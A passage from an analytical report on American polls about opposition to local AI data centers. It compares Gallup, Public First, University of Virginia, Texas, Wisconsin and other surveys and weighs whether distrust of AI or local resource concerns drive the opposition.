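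Views on the environment divided people more than party or region did. Among adults who worry about the quality of the environment, 78% opposed a local data center, compared with 52% of those who do not worry. Among those who worry about the availability and affordability of energy, 73% were opposed, compared with 65% of those who do not. The correlation between worry and opposition, measured by phi (the correlation for a two-by-two table), is about 0.25 for the environment and about 0.08 for energy.

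In those figures, environmental worry by itself also explains little of the opposition, because most adults who do not worry about the environment still oppose a data center. For the two percentages to average 71%, about 73% of adults must worry about the environment, so worried opponents make up about 57% of all adults.

The interview itself may have made some respondents more likely to oppose a data center by drawing their attention to environmental harm, although Gallup's figures cannot show by how much. Gallup asked both questions in its annual poll on the environment, after asking respondents how much they worried about the environmental impact of AI data centers. On that earlier question, 46% said they worried a great deal and 24% a fair amount. The share worrying a great deal was 56% among Democrats and 27% among Republicans.

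### The reasons opponents gave

In April, Gallup asked members of its web panel to explain in their own words why they favored or opposed a local data center and grouped the answers. The table combines the figures for opponents from The Washington Times (2026) and Zeale's *Gallup finds most Americans oppose building AI data centers near them*.

| Reason for opposing a local data center | Share of opponents |
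|---|---:|
| Use of resources, including water, energy and land | 50% |
| Quality of life, including traffic, health and property values | 22% |
| Cost of living, including utility bills | 20% |
| Pollution, including noise | 16% |
| Dislike or distrust of AI in general | 14% |
| Specific concerns about AI, such as misuse, privacy and overreliance | 13% |
| Jobs, or AI replacing workers | 12% |

Within the largest group, 18% of opponents mentioned water and 18% mentioned energy. About one in seven cited dislike or distrust of AI. Zeale concluded that the opposition seemed to come from environmental and quality-of-life concerns rather than objections to AI itself.

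That conclusion leaves out the last three rows, which all involve AI at least in part. The percentages add up to well over 100, so some people gave several reasons, and the published totals do not show how many mentioned AI in any form. The share is at least 14%, if the three groups overlap as much as possible, and at most 39%, if nobody gave more than one of the three reasons. AI would be a minor theme at 14%, but at 39% it would be the second most common, after the use of resources.

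Supporters rarely mentioned AI either. Two-thirds cited economic benefits, and 55% specifically cited jobs. Engadget's *Americans really don't want AI data centers close to their homes* reports that 9% said they already used AI, 6% said AI was the future or inevitable, and 1% said they supported AI or technology in general.

People answering an open question usually write down the first thing or two that comes to mind, so a reason can matter to them even if they leave it out. Far more people express a concern when a pollster names it. When Change Research asked registered voters in December 2025 about the effect of data centers' electricity use on energy prices, 88% were at least somewhat concerned. Only about one in five of the data center opponents in Gallup's poll raised the cost of living unprompted. The samples and questions differ, but many of the other four-fifths probably also mind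 paying more for electricity. Similarly, opponents who did not mention AI may still object to it. When University of Virginia researchers listed possible influences, including AI development, a large majority of respondents said that at least five had affected their view.

Some objections about resources may also depend on people's opinions of AI. Gallup's category included complaints that data centers waste resources, and whether someone considers water wasted depends on what they think of its use. Nuclear plants also need large amounts of cooling water, but they produce electricity that people nearby can use. Someone who sees little value in AI has less reason to accept the same demand for water from a data center. They could sincerely give water use as their reason and still drop the objection if the building served a purpose they liked.

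The reasons people give are still useful evidence of which arguments they have absorbed and are willing to repeat. A developer would be taking a risk by ignoring complaints about water just because they might really be about AI. But stated reasons can't show how many opponents would change their minds if one feature of a data center changed.

*How Sovereign Control, Decarbonization, and Energy Costs Shape Public Support* describes a more direct test of this, a conjoint experiment in Germany in which respondents judged hypothetical data centers with randomly varied features. This let the researchers measure the effect of each feature without asking people for their reasons. Respondents strongly preferred data centers run by German or European firms to those run by American or Chinese ones, and this effect was large even compared with that of a substantial rise in electricity prices. The operator's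 nationality is hardly an issue in American polls, so the German results do not transfer directly, but they show that a feature with no effect on a neighborhood's water or traffic can change how people feel about a data center.

### Why the two polls cannot be combined

Local opposition was 32% in Ansolabehere's poll and 71% in Gallup's four months later. Only part of this 39-point difference reflects a rise in opposition. Change Research asked the same question in December and April and recorded a 13-point rise. Much of the remaining difference must come from how the polls worked. About 28% of Ansolabehere's respondents took neither side, compared with 3% of Gallup's. Among respondents who took a side, opposition was 44% in Ansolabehere's poll, almost the same as in POLITICO's first poll in January, and 72% in Gallup's.

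A third survey got very different results from Ansolabehere's just a month later. *AI Data Centers Are Not Popular, But Does It Matter?* (Clark and Halsey, 2026) describes this survey, which YouGov ran for the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) in December 2025. More than 60% of the 2,247 registered voters surveyed opposed a data center in their local area, and more than a quarter were not sure.

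Before answering, everyone in the Caltech survey read that a Microsoft data center in Iowa had used 11.5 million gallons of water in one month to train an AI model, along with about 110 gigawatt-hours of electricity. A randomly chosen third also read that the water would fill 17 Olympic swimming pools or supply seven golf courses for a month. Another third read that the electricity would power 100,000 homes or an aluminum smelter. These comparisons made little difference to the answers. The basic text may have had a large effect, but the experiment could not measure it because every respondent read that text.

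Ansolabehere's ranking and Gallup's can't be reliably combined. People preferred a data center to a petrochemical plant in November, and a nuclear plant to a data center in March. This would put nuclear plants first and petrochemical plants last only if opinion of data centers had stayed the same relative to opinion of petrochemical plants, and nobody asked about petrochemical plants again in March. Converting Gallup's answers to Ansolabehere's scale doesn't make the scores comparable, because Gallup offered no neutral answer. The conversion gives about .44 for the nuclear plant and .29 for the data center, which is below the .37 for a petrochemical plant in November. Route Fifty's *Data centers are Americans’ least favored development, poll finds* (2026) reports an August poll that avoids the problem by asking about ten kinds of development, of which a data center had the least support.

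The comparisons within each poll are more reliable, since the same people judged each facility in the same interview. People were more willing to accept a data center than a petrochemical plant in November, and less willing to accept a data center than a nuclear plant in March. Neither comparison shows how much of the opposition to data centers is due to AI. A car factory and a nuclear plant differ from a data center in their jobs, risks and familiarity, as well as in what they produce.

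The Caltech survey comes closer to testing the link with AI because it recorded how often respondents used AI chatbots. Clark and Halsey report that moderate and heavy users were 20% more supportive of a local data center than other people and 20% less likely to oppose one. This connects AI use to support for data centers among individuals, not only across parties or regions. But daily chatbot users may still want the government to regulate the company that makes the chatbot. The survey also described the data center as a place for training AI, which might have made the link stronger than a plainer description would have.

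## The Public First and University of Virginia studies: the building or the AI inside it

A pollster could measure how much AI adds to opposition to data centers by keeping the building the same and changing what its computers do. Public First came close to this in its August 2026 survey for ITIF, which asked 2,007 adults about data centers for training AI, for online banking and for government records. Researchers at the University of Virginia instead ran a randomized experiment that compared a data center with three other kinds of facility. Both groups concluded that people who oppose data centers are largely reacting to AI. Public First's figures partly support that conclusion, but the Virginia experiment supports it less than the researchers suggest.

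### Ten kinds of local development

Public First asked whether people would support or oppose each of ten developments in their community. The data center was the only one with more opponents than supporters, according to ITIF.

| Development in the respondent's community | Oppose | Support | Net support |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Housing | 15% | 58% | +43 |
| Road or highway | 18% | 48% | +30 |
| Solar farm | 22% | 47% | +25 |
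| Wind farm | 22% | 43% | +21 |
| Warehouse | 23% | 44% | +21 |
| Train station | 25% | 43% | +18 |
| Shopping mall | 26% | 42% | +16 |
| Offices | 25% | 35% | +10 |
| Power plant or other electric infrastructure | 33% | 35% | +2 |
| Data center | 46% | 26% | −20 |

Among these respondents, net support for a warehouse was 41 points higher than for a data center, so size, looks, or a general dislike of construction can't explain much of the data center's unpopularity. Electricity and water use might, since a warehouse needs far less of both. Respondents were about evenly divided on a power plant, which is closer to a data center in pollution and noise. But that survey question also covered other electric infrastructure, and a power plant supplies its neighbors with electricity, while a data center competes with them for it.

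The survey also asked about nearby land with no other viable use. Among all adults, 49% would leave it empty and 33% would rather have a data center there. Among people planning to vote Democratic in the midterms, 56% preferred empty land, compared with 44% of those planning to vote Republican. The question's premise rules out the objection that a data center takes up land that could hold homes or farms, but not other ordinary objections, such as power use and noise.

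Seb Wride, Public First's head of research, took the results to mean that developers have been drawn into "an otherwise intangible argument about how fast to move on AI", rather than facing ordinary local resistance to a large building. The results for the ten developments alone cannot show that, but a second set of questions in the survey comes closer.

### What the computers are for

Public First asked whether people wanted more data centers built in the United States for each of three purposes, and whether they wanted more offices built.

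| More of these in the United States | Oppose | Support | Net support |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Data centers for online banking, video streaming and photo storage | 24% | 42% | +18 |
| Data centers for government data | 26% | 37% | +11 |
| Offices for an American tech company's new AI laboratory | 29% | 34% | +5 |
| Data centers for training AI models | 33% | 31% | −2 |

ITIF's table shows that 42% of respondents support data centers for online banking or video streaming, although ITIF describes this as a majority of Americans. Supporters made up 64% of the people who took a side, and about a third of respondents took neither side.

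Even so, net support was 20 points lower for training AI than for banking and video. ITIF's release does not say whether every respondent rated all four items or Public First randomly gave each person one. The margin of error on the difference would be about 5 points at most in the first case and about 10 points in the second, assuming about 500 people saw each item, so chance is an unlikely explanation either way.

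But the design affects what the 20 points mean. People who see several purposes in a list can tell that the pollster is asking whether purpose matters to them, and some may turn a mild preference into a firm answer. In a split-sample experiment, respondents don't see the other purposes, so they can't compare them.

ITIF also gives the figures for voters of each party and for the youngest adults.

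| Net support for more data centers in America | For online banking | For training AI | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All adults | +18 | −2 | −20 |
| Planning to vote Democratic | +14 | −12 | −26 |
| Planning to vote Republican | +35 | +22 | −13 |
| Youngest adults | +16 | −7 | −23 |

Republicans still supported data centers for AI by a wide margin, while Democrats and the youngest adults went from net support to net opposition. A data center's purpose seems to matter twice as much to Democrats as to Republicans (26 points versus 13), but the reliability of this comparison also depends on the survey design. Assuming about 750 respondents planned to vote for each party, the margin of error on that 13-point difference would be roughly 10 points if everyone rated all four items, and more than 20 if each person saw only one.

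The totals also give a rough idea of how many opponents care about a data center's purpose. Opposition was 33% for training AI and 24% for banking, so at least 9% of adults opposed the first but not the second. They make up a little over a quarter of those who opposed data centers for AI. The rest may all oppose more data centers of any kind, but the share who object only to AI could be higher.

Some of that quarter may object to electricity use. AI chips draw far more power than the equipment in an ordinary data center, and a well-informed respondent could prefer the banking data center just because of that. The question about laboratory offices helps separate this objection from opposition to AI, because an AI company's offices need about as much power and water as anyone else's. Yet 29% of adults opposed building more of them in America, while only 25% opposed an office complex in their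 own community. People usually tolerate a building somewhere in the country more than one nearby, so if AI made no difference, one would expect less opposition to the laboratory offices. The gap is small, and the question also mentioned a tech company, which some people may dislike whatever it makes. It is still the survey's best evidence that some of the objection is to AI and not to what a data center consumes.

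All four questions were about the country as a whole. When Public First asked about a data center in the respondent's community and gave no purpose, 46% were opposed, 13 points more than the share who opposed data centers for training AI somewhere in America. A data center's proximity seems to affect opposition at least as much as its use for AI. That is hard to reconcile with Wride's claim that developers are not facing ordinary local resistance.

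### People who think AI is bad for society

Public First's *The opposition to data centers* (2026), a set of slides on the survey, adds that people who believe AI is bad for society are "considerably more opposed" to data centers than other people are. They also tend to be more negative about other developments, but the gap is "far wider" for data centers.

The second finding matters more than the first. Some people are gloomy about most things, and they would say that AI is bad for society and that they don't want a data center even if they saw no connection between the two. Comparing data centers with other developments helps account for this. If, hypothetically, people with a low opinion of AI were 10 points more likely than others to oppose a warehouse and 30 points more likely to oppose a data center, general gloom could account for about 10 of the 30 points, and something more specific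 would have to explain the other 20.

That could be the view of AI itself or something correlated with it. People who worry about the environment may oppose data centers because of their water use and distrust AI for the same reason, but they wouldn't have that objection to a train station. Democrats are more opposed to data centers than Republicans, so party could also explain part of the gap. The slide headings give the gap's direction but not its size, so they can't be used to calculate a correlation like those for worry about the environment and energy in Gallup's poll.

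The finding is also about opinions of AI, not support for regulating it. If most people who like AI also want the government to test the most powerful models, data center opponents may be only slightly more likely than others to support regulation, even if they are much more likely to think AI is harmful.

Other slides seem to contradict Wride's emphasis on AI. Resource use was people's top worry about data centers. When Public First made respondents choose between considerations, they focused on resources and costs, and those inclined to oppose a data center cared most about resources. When respondents chose between kinds of data center, water use mattered more than the number of permanent jobs. The most popular policies were also about costs. Route Fifty reports overwhelming support for making data centers pay their full electricity costs and for giving residents a binding vote on local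 projects. A permanent statewide ban had less support, but its net approval was still +20.

These results are compatible if people who think AI is harmful are less willing to tolerate its water use, which may also be true of the opponents in Gallup's poll. People who felt this way would name water as the main issue, but opinions of AI would still predict who in the survey was opposed.

The rise in opposition during 2026 is harder to attribute to AI. Public First found that between January and July many more people came to believe that data centers raise electricity bills, deplete the water supply and harm the planet. At an ITIF webinar, Wride said that views of how data centers affect local areas were changing unusually fast. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's surveys, opinions of AI stayed stable while local opposition rose. Public First also reported in its slides that negative opinions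 of AI were growing from year to year, but such a slow change would not produce so steep a rise in a few months. Opinions of AI may help explain who opposes data centers, but not why opposition had grown so much by the summer.

### Fifteen countries

Public First had also asked about data centers in a global survey earlier in the year. It polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, among them Canada, Japan, Poland, Brazil and Vietnam, according to GZERO Media (2026). Americans were the least likely to support building more AI data centers. In the United States 26% were in favor, compared with 74% in Nigeria and 65% in India, as Daily Caller News Foundation's *Americans really don’t want new AI data centers, poll suggests* (2026) reports. (ITIF's survey also found 26% support in August, but for a data center in the respondent's own community.)

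On this question the United States was not far from other rich countries, although Public First's slides call the opposition "uniquely American". The Daily Caller News Foundation put support in Britain, Germany and France at about 30%, and the trade publication TechInformed put it at roughly a third. With about 1,200 people polled in each country, a gap of 4 points would be only just larger than chance would be likely to produce.

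Americans differ more from Europeans when asked about a data center nearby. The magazine Social Europe cites a finding that 63% of Americans say a data center next door would be bad news. In European countries the share was a third to a half of that, or about 21% to 32%. If both results are right, Europeans are nearly as unenthusiastic as Americans about building more data centers but much less worried about living beside one. Social Europe suggests that one reason is that Europe isn't leading the race to build frontier AI, and local fights over gigantic data centers haven't spread there as they have in the United States.

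GZERO Media reports that Americans and Canadians were the most negative about whether AI would make society better, followed by people in France, Britain and Germany. Nigerians were the most positive, followed by people in Vietnam, India and Brazil. Nigeria, Vietnam and India were also among the countries most in favor of building data centers. This fits the idea that people who dislike AI oppose data centers, but similar comparisons between groups misled researchers before Robinson. The countries that welcome both also tend to be poorer and growing faster, and their people may welcome most kinds of investment.

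Canada is hard to reconcile with the idea that opinions of AI are the main cause of opposition to data centers. Canadians were about as negative about AI as Americans were, so their opposition should be nearly as strong, yet the United States stands out. Public First offers a narrower explanation in its slides, that Democrats are a big part of the reason. Party politics may have turned doubts about AI that exist in several countries into opposition to data centers in the United States.

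### The University of Virginia experiment

The university's National Security Institute tested whether opposition to data centers is more than "NIMBYism" (from "not in my backyard"), the tendency to resist a nearby project even when one accepts that it benefits the country. The experiment, described in *The Data Center Backlash is Not About Data Centers* (Cole, 2026), used a politically representative national sample of 809 adults. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a data center, a distribution warehouse, a nuclear power plant or a landfill, and asked how they would feel about having that facility within 10 miles of their home. Each person saw only one facility, so they could not adjust their answer about one to contrast with another.

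People liked the warehouse most and the landfill least. The data center came third, behind the nuclear plant, the same order Gallup found in March. The ranking doesn't show how much more people liked one facility than another. With about 200 people per facility, a gap between two facilities would have to be about 10 percentage points to be clearly more than chance. The 18-point gap in Gallup's poll would be large enough.

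Respondents also rated how much the facility would benefit them, their neighborhood, their town or city, their state and the country. The data center had the lowest ratings for local benefits, but its rating for national benefits was almost as high as the nuclear plant's. It was the only facility whose expected benefits grew with distance from home. Expected benefits to the town or city explained much of people's willingness to accept a facility.

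Respondents wrote down what had come to mind. Among those who judged a warehouse, 33% mentioned jobs, always positively, compared with 15% of those who judged a data center. That difference is too large to be chance. A fifth of the data center comments about jobs were skeptical, but they came from only about six of roughly 200 people.

Finally, respondents rated how opportunistic the company behind the facility was, for example whether it would break promises or hurt the community to get ahead. They considered data center developers the most opportunistic of the four and warehouse builders the least.

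The University of Virginia concludes from these results that people weigh the pros and cons of a landfill, warehouse or nuclear plant, but judge the whole AI industry when they evaluate a data center. Maura Austin, one of the researchers, was more tentative in an interview for Kutner's *UVA study says fears about data centers aren't really about data centers* (2026): "We think people are channeling that resistance into data centers."

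The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that people dislike data centers. Random assignment shows that the type of facility caused the differences in the answers, but each type combines several features. A data center differs from a warehouse in electricity and water use, permanent jobs and connection with AI, all at once. Cole explains that the researchers chose the warehouse because both facilities are associated with Big Tech (the warehouse through Amazon, the data center through AI) but differ in resources and jobs. By that logic, the gap between the two reflects resources and jobs.

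Cole answers that people now dislike AI more than Amazon, which may well be true. But if people feel differently about the two industries, the warehouse comparison doesn't control for feelings about Big Tech, and the experiment can't separate those feelings from concerns about water or jobs.

The ratings of benefits also point toward NIMBYism. Cole describes a key pattern behind NIMBYism in which a project's burdens fall on the neighborhood while its benefits go elsewhere, and respondents expected this of a data center. A person could give all of these answers without having an opinion of AI.

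The ratings of developers are the strongest evidence for the university's conclusion, because they concern the companies rather than the building. But people who already dislike a project are likely to think badly of its developer. The researchers randomly assigned the facility, not the company's reputation, so they cannot tell whether dislike of the project or of the developer came first. Distrust of a developer who might break promises about jobs or water is also different from distrust of AI, although both could lead someone to want stricter rules for the companies involved.

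The university's own June survey of more than 3,200 adults complicates the conclusion further. It asked about a local data center "to support artificial intelligence", and 65% were opposed. The university counted the words opponents used to explain why. "Water" and "power" were by far the most common in both parties, followed by words such as "environment", "noise" and "pollution". AI was not among the eight most common. Respondents may have seen no need to repeat it, since the question had already mentioned it, and most opponents did say AI development influenced them when the researchers listed it. People who did not support a data center said they would do so for a median of $10,000, which looks more like compensation for a local nuisance than the amount it would take to give up an objection on principle.

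The University of Virginia's profile of data center supporters, based on a July survey of 1,991 adults, cannot settle the question either. The researchers looked for patterns by demographics and by which version of the survey people received, which can show who supports data centers but not what those supporters think of AI.

### Why mentioning AI hardly changes local answers

If many people oppose data centers because of AI, mentioning AI in the question should increase opposition. In Change Research's April test, mentioning AI made almost no difference to answers about a local data center and raised opposition to building data centers nationally by only 4 points. Four months later, Public First found that a data center's purpose had a much larger effect. Both results can be right because the two pollsters compared different things.

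Change Research either mentioned AI or left it out, while Public First replaced it with a different, specific use. People who already have AI in mind learn nothing new when it is mentioned, but they do learn something from a mention of online banking.

Public First's national figures can illustrate this. Opposition was 33% for AI and 24% for banking. Suppose that 80% of people think of AI when they hear "data center" and the other 20% think of something like banking. Opposition to a data center with no stated purpose would then be

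0.8 × 33% + 0.2 × 24% ≈ 31%

Mentioning AI would raise this by 2 points, and mentioning banking would lower it by 7. A test with a margin of error of about 4 points could easily miss a 2-point effect. In January, a quarter of the adults in POLITICO's poll did not know what a data center was mainly for. Fewer people would have connected data centers with AI then, so the same test might have shown a larger effect.

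Another way to reconcile the results, less favorable to Public First's conclusion, is that a data center's purpose may matter when people think about the country but not when they think about living near one. Deciding whether America needs more data centers requires considering what they are for, but people can object to noise next door whether the computers are training AI or storing photos. Public First varied the purpose only in its national questions, so its survey doesn't rule this out.

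A split-sample experiment with three versions of a question about a local data center could distinguish these explanations. The table shows the results expected under each explanation.

| Why people oppose a local data center | Opposition if it is for online banking | Opposition if no purpose is given | Opposition if it is for training AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| They dislike AI and assume that any data center is for AI | lower | higher | higher |
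| They dislike AI but don't assume this | lower | lower | higher |
| They dislike the building, whatever it is for | same | same | same |

Change Research in effect compared the last two columns and found them equal. That counts against the middle explanation but doesn't distinguish between the other two, because Change Research didn't test a version that takes AI away.

The blogger Andy Masley notes that in a Heatmap poll about several kinds of building, an "AI data center" did meaningfully worse than a "traditional data center", a label that tells people the building is not for AI. The traditional data center also did much worse than other types of building, so removing AI from the description recovered only part of the support. Masley doubts that people oppose buildings to punish the companies behind them. People could reduce Amazon's power by blocking its warehouses, yet warehouses are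 among the most popular buildings in the country.

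## Texas and other states: party, town and country

If distrust of AI lies behind opposition to data centers, the groups that expect the most harm from AI should also be the most opposed to having a data center nearby. This is roughly true in Texas. The Texas Politics Project (2026), a polling program at the University of Texas, surveyed 1,200 registered voters from June 5 to 12, with a margin of error of about 3.5 points after weighting. It found that 29% supported building a data center in their community and 56% opposed it, while 49% expected AI to hurt the economy and 29% expected it to help.

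### Texas by party, place and sex

Henson (2026), the project's director, breaks down both answers by party and by place in *Texans’ Opposition to Data Centers Aligns with Their Ambivalence Toward AI*.

| Texas voters, June 2026 | Support a local data center | Oppose one | Expect AI to hurt the economy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All | 29% | 56% | 49% |
| Republicans | 42% | 44% | 40% |
| Independents | 17% | 62% | 47% |
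| Democrats | 15% | 71% | 61% |
| Urban | 36% | 45% | 36% |
| Suburban | 25% | 60% | 54% |
| Rural | 22% | 62% | 55% |

Republicans were about evenly split overall, but 30% were strongly opposed and only 14% strongly in favor. Suburban and rural voters gave almost the same answers, while urban voters differed from both. Half of rural voters were strongly opposed. If about 200 of the 1,200 voters lived in rural areas, the margin of error on the 17-point gap between rural and urban opposition would be about 10 points, so the gap is probably real but its size is uncertain.

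In both parties, women were 12 points more likely than men to oppose a local data center, by 50% to 38% among Republicans and 76% to 64% among Democrats. The gap in support was larger among Republicans, with 52% of men and 31% of women in favor, than among Democrats, with 18% of men and 11% of women in favor. This pattern may not hold everywhere, because Clark and Halsey found no difference between men and women in their December 2025 national survey.

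### Conservative and opposed

Rural Texas is the most Republican part of the state, and Republicans are less opposed to data centers than Democrats, so if only party mattered, opposition would be slightly lower in rural areas than in cities. In June, Greg Abbott, the Republican governor, led the Democrat Gina Hinojosa by 55% to 31% among rural voters, while the two were about even in urban areas, according to the Texas Politics Project. If Abbott's supporters had answered like Republicans, Hinojosa's like Democrats and everyone else like independents, rural opposition would have been about 3 points lower than urban opposition, but it was 17 points higher. The rural-urban gap among people of the same party is therefore probably closer to 20 points.

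The project repeated its question in August and got nearly the same result, with 30% in support and 57% opposed. Among rural voters, 60% opposed a local data center and 61% planned to vote for Abbott. At least 21% must have done both, and the figure would be 37% if the two were unrelated. These voters had little reason to see a conflict between the two positions, because Abbott had written to state regulators on June 10 supporting tighter rules on data centers' use of energy and water and calling for their sales tax exemption to be repealed.

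The Texas Tribune (2026) identified 248 planned data centers in Texas, most of them in Republican-leaning rural counties, so rural Texans have a direct reason to be interested in the subject. About half of the sites are outside any city, where local governments have less power to regulate. In the June poll, 49% of rural voters had heard a lot about data centers, compared with 36% of urban voters, but about 60% of voters had heard a lot about AI wherever they lived. The difference between rural and urban voters may therefore reflect news about construction more than news about AI. However, the poll did not measure how close voters lived to a data center, and people in a county with many proposals may not live near one.

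### Why Henson sees a link with AI

Henson bases the argument on four observations. The groups most opposed to data centers are also the most pessimistic about AI. Opposition extends well beyond the areas where companies are building, so many opponents have little or no experience of a data center. More Texans had heard a lot about AI (61%) than about data centers (39%), so AI could be the more familiar subject and shape their views of data centers. Earlier data centers for cloud computing and cryptocurrency met little resistance in Texas. Henson doesn't claim that the poll proves a connection between views of AI and opposition to data centers, and notes that it didn't include a question about why people opposed them.

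AI data centers are also much larger and use far more electricity, which is another possible explanation for the last observation. Public resistance might have grown just as fast if companies had built data centers this large for cloud storage.

Groups' views on data centers also match their views on AI only loosely. Independents were closer to Democrats than to Republicans on data centers, but closer to Republicans on AI's economic effects. Among age groups, the two sets of views may not match at all. Texans aged 18 to 29 were the most optimistic about AI's effect on their careers, with 41% expecting it to help and 29% expecting it to hurt. Yet in Heatmap's national poll, younger adults were the age group most opposed to data centers.

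Even if the groups most opposed to data centers were always the most pessimistic about AI, that would be weak evidence that the same individuals hold both views. The Texas figures, which imply that about 29% of the sample lived in cities, allow a rough calculation. If opposition to a data center and pessimism about AI were unrelated among city dwellers, and also unrelated among everyone else, about 28.0% of all Texans would hold both views, compared with 27.4% if the two views were unrelated across the whole state. The differences between places would therefore produce a correlation (phi) of only about 0.02. The same calculation for party gives about 0.05, assuming that half the sample was Republican, 40% Democratic and 10% independent.

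The real correlation could be very different, because the statewide totals show only that between 5% and 49% of voters both opposed a local data center and expected AI to hurt the economy.

The August poll offers some evidence that Texans judge AI and data centers separately. 46% of voters expected AI to hurt the economy, and 32% expected it to help. For building more data centers, 42% expected a positive effect on the U.S. economy and 35% a negative one. So at least 11% of voters expected AI to hurt the economy but didn't expect the same of data centers.

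Their complaints about data centers were mostly about local effects. Sixty-one percent expected harm to the natural environment nearby, 57% to the reliability of the water supply, and 56% to local energy bills and to the electric grid. In both parties and among independents, more people expected harm than benefit on all of these and on the quality of life nearby. These worries could explain much of the opposition, but they don't rule out concern about AI as another cause. The Texas Politics Project found that by October, 52% of Texas voters expected AI to have a negative impact on humanity.

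### Wisconsin has figures for individuals

Unlike the Texas poll, a Wisconsin poll breaks down views on data centers by views on AI. In February 2026, Marquette Law School (2026) asked the state's registered voters whether the benefits of data centers outweigh the costs or the reverse, and whether companies are developing AI too quickly. Among those who thought AI was moving too quickly, 79% said the costs of data centers outweigh the benefits, compared with 45% of those who thought its pace was about right or too slow.

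Overall, 70% said the costs were greater, which implies that nearly three-quarters of voters thought AI was moving too quickly. About 58% of voters held both views, compared with about 51% if the views had been unrelated. The correlation (phi) is about 0.33, higher than the 0.25 between opposition and worry about the environment in Gallup's poll. The 34-point gap would have a margin of error of less than 10 points with a sample of around 850, the usual size of Marquette's Wisconsin polls.

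Party alone cannot explain this gap. In the same poll, 55% of Republicans, 76% of independents and 85% of Democrats said the costs of data centers were greater. If only party mattered, at least 55% of the people comfortable with AI's pace would have said so, even if all of them were Republicans, but only 45% did. Something else, such as worry about the environment, could still explain people's views on both data centers and AI's pace.

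This is close to, but not the same as, the overlap between opposing a data center and wanting AI slowed or regulated. Someone can think that data centers cost Wisconsin more than they bring in and still accept one in their own town. Someone can also think that AI is moving too quickly without supporting a particular law.

Marquette also asked voters to choose the two most important of five drawbacks of data centers. Water use came first with 52%, but 45% chose the statement that AI "is not something we should develop". Higher electricity prices got 35%, the need for new power plants 31%, and the loss of rural land 20%. The 45% is far above the 14% of opponents who told Gallup in their own words that they disliked or distrusted AI. Part of the difference comes from the format. Respondents chose an average of 1.8 options, so the average option got about 37%. Electricity was also split between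 two options, while all objections to AI fell under one. Still, voters could have skipped the statement about AI, as most did with the one about rural land, and it goes much further than a call for regulation.

### How Wisconsin's parties separated

In October 2025, Wisconsin's parties hardly differed on data centers. Charles Franklin, who directs the Marquette poll, noted this at the time and linked it to the issue being new and not yet part of candidates' campaigns, according to The Center Square's *Wisconsin voters believe data center costs not worth the benefit* (2025). The later figures come from Marquette Law School's *Marquette Law Poll finds Crowley leading Tiffany among likely voters* (2026).

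| Wisconsin: costs of data centers outweigh benefits | Republicans | Independents | Democrats | Gap between the parties |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| October 2025 | 53% | 55% | 56% | 3 |
| February 2026 | 55% | 76% | 85% | 30 |
| March 2026 | 62% | 69% | 77% | 15 |
| July 2026 | 67% | 71% | 88% | 21 |
| August 2026 | 64% | 80% | 94% | 30 |

The October question also mentioned that Microsoft had dropped a project after local opposition, so the first change may partly reflect the different wording. The gap between the parties then halved between February and March before growing again. Swings like that are partly chance, since each party makes up less than half of a sample of about 900. But over the whole period, opposition rose by 38 points among Democrats and 11 among Republicans, a difference too large to be chance. Both parties also became more negative in the national polls, Democrats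 more than Republicans.

In August, 67% of Wisconsin voters favored banning data center construction for at least a year, including 83% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans. At least 11% of Republicans must have thought that the costs of data centers outweigh the benefits without favoring the ban. Only 5% of all voters called data centers their most important issue, compared with 43% for inflation and the cost of living.

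The pattern by place in Wisconsin was different from the one in Texas, where the cities were the least opposed even though they had more Democrats. In February, 80% of respondents in the city of Milwaukee said the costs of data centers were greater than the benefits, the highest share in the state. The lowest was 62%, in the rest of the Milwaukee area. The share was 67% in Green Bay and Appleton, 75% in Madison, and 75% in the rest of the state. Party probably explains some of the variation within Wisconsin, because Milwaukee is heavily Democratic and many of its suburbs are Republican.

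### Virginia and New Jersey

In Virginia, the share of voters comfortable with a local data center has fallen from 69% in 2023 to 35%, Halper and colleagues report. Among Democrats it fell further, from 72% to 28%. If Democrats made up about a third of voters in both polls, comfort among everyone else fell from about 67% to 39%. Democrats therefore went from being slightly more comfortable than other voters to noticeably less comfortable.

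Loudoun County, part of the dense cluster of data centers outside Washington, D.C., has lowered its property tax rate by 30% over a decade, helped by revenue from data centers. Yet 51% of Loudoun voters thought data centers were making their tax bills worse, and only 25% saw a positive effect on property tax rates. These figures come from only 160 interviews, but even with a margin of error of about 8 points, the share who saw a positive effect is well below half. Voters far from the cluster had also turned against data centers.

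In New Jersey, Stockton University polled 642 registered voters in April 2026, and 56% said they would support a local ban on AI data centers, according to NJBIZ's *Stockton poll*. Stockton University's *AI and Data Centers* (2026) reports that 41% of voters in the same survey expected society's growing use of AI to make their lives worse, and 27% expected it to make them better. Even if everyone in the first group supported a ban, at least 15% of voters, or more than a quarter of the ban's supporters, would support one without expecting AI to make their lives worse. In the same survey, 81% were concerned about data centers' effect on electricity prices, far more than expected AI to make their lives worse.

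Another New Jersey poll that month found 65% in favor of a temporary moratorium and 32% against, with strong support across party lines (Friedman, 2026, *Most NJ voters want temporary halt to building data centers, poll finds*). Fairleigh Dickinson University conducted the poll for the International Union of Operating Engineers, whose members work in construction. The proposed moratorium would last until New Jersey builds more power plants, so the question concerned electricity supply, not the pace of AI development.

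By late October, 65% of New Jersey voters opposed data centers in their own communities, but voters were evenly divided on building them elsewhere, according to New Jersey Globe (2026). If objections to AI were the main reason for opposition, location should matter less.

### Which states would ban data centers?

Caltech tried to compare all the states in one survey. *Data Centers Are Spooking Americans* (Clark, Halsey and Alvarez, 2026) reports that YouGov asked 2,187 people in March about a national ban on data centers. Thirty-five percent supported it, 20% opposed it and 45% were not sure. YouGov then asked those who had not supported a national ban about a ban in their state, and those who had supported neither about a ban in their county. The share supporting a ban at any level rose to 46% after the state question and 52% after the county question.

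In the whole sample, 32% supported a proposed data center in their county. About 10% supported both this data center and a ban. Clark and colleagues take this as a sign of confusion, and it may well be, but some of these people might want a general ban with exceptions for projects they like. Maine's governor took a similar position, vetoing the state's moratorium because it had no exemption for a data center planned at a closed mill.

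In every state but Wyoming and Alaska, more respondents supported a state or national ban than opposed a state ban. Clark and colleagues describe support as overwhelming in Maine, Vermont, Maryland and Georgia, and as high but not overwhelming in Virginia, Texas and Ohio, where data centers are concentrated. The samples are too small to conclude from this that people become more tolerant of data centers once they have them. If YouGov interviewed people in proportion to population, it reached about four people each in Vermont and Wyoming, about nine in Maine, and fewer than 60 in Virginia, where the margin of error would be about 13 points.

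### Agreement on limits, but less on worry

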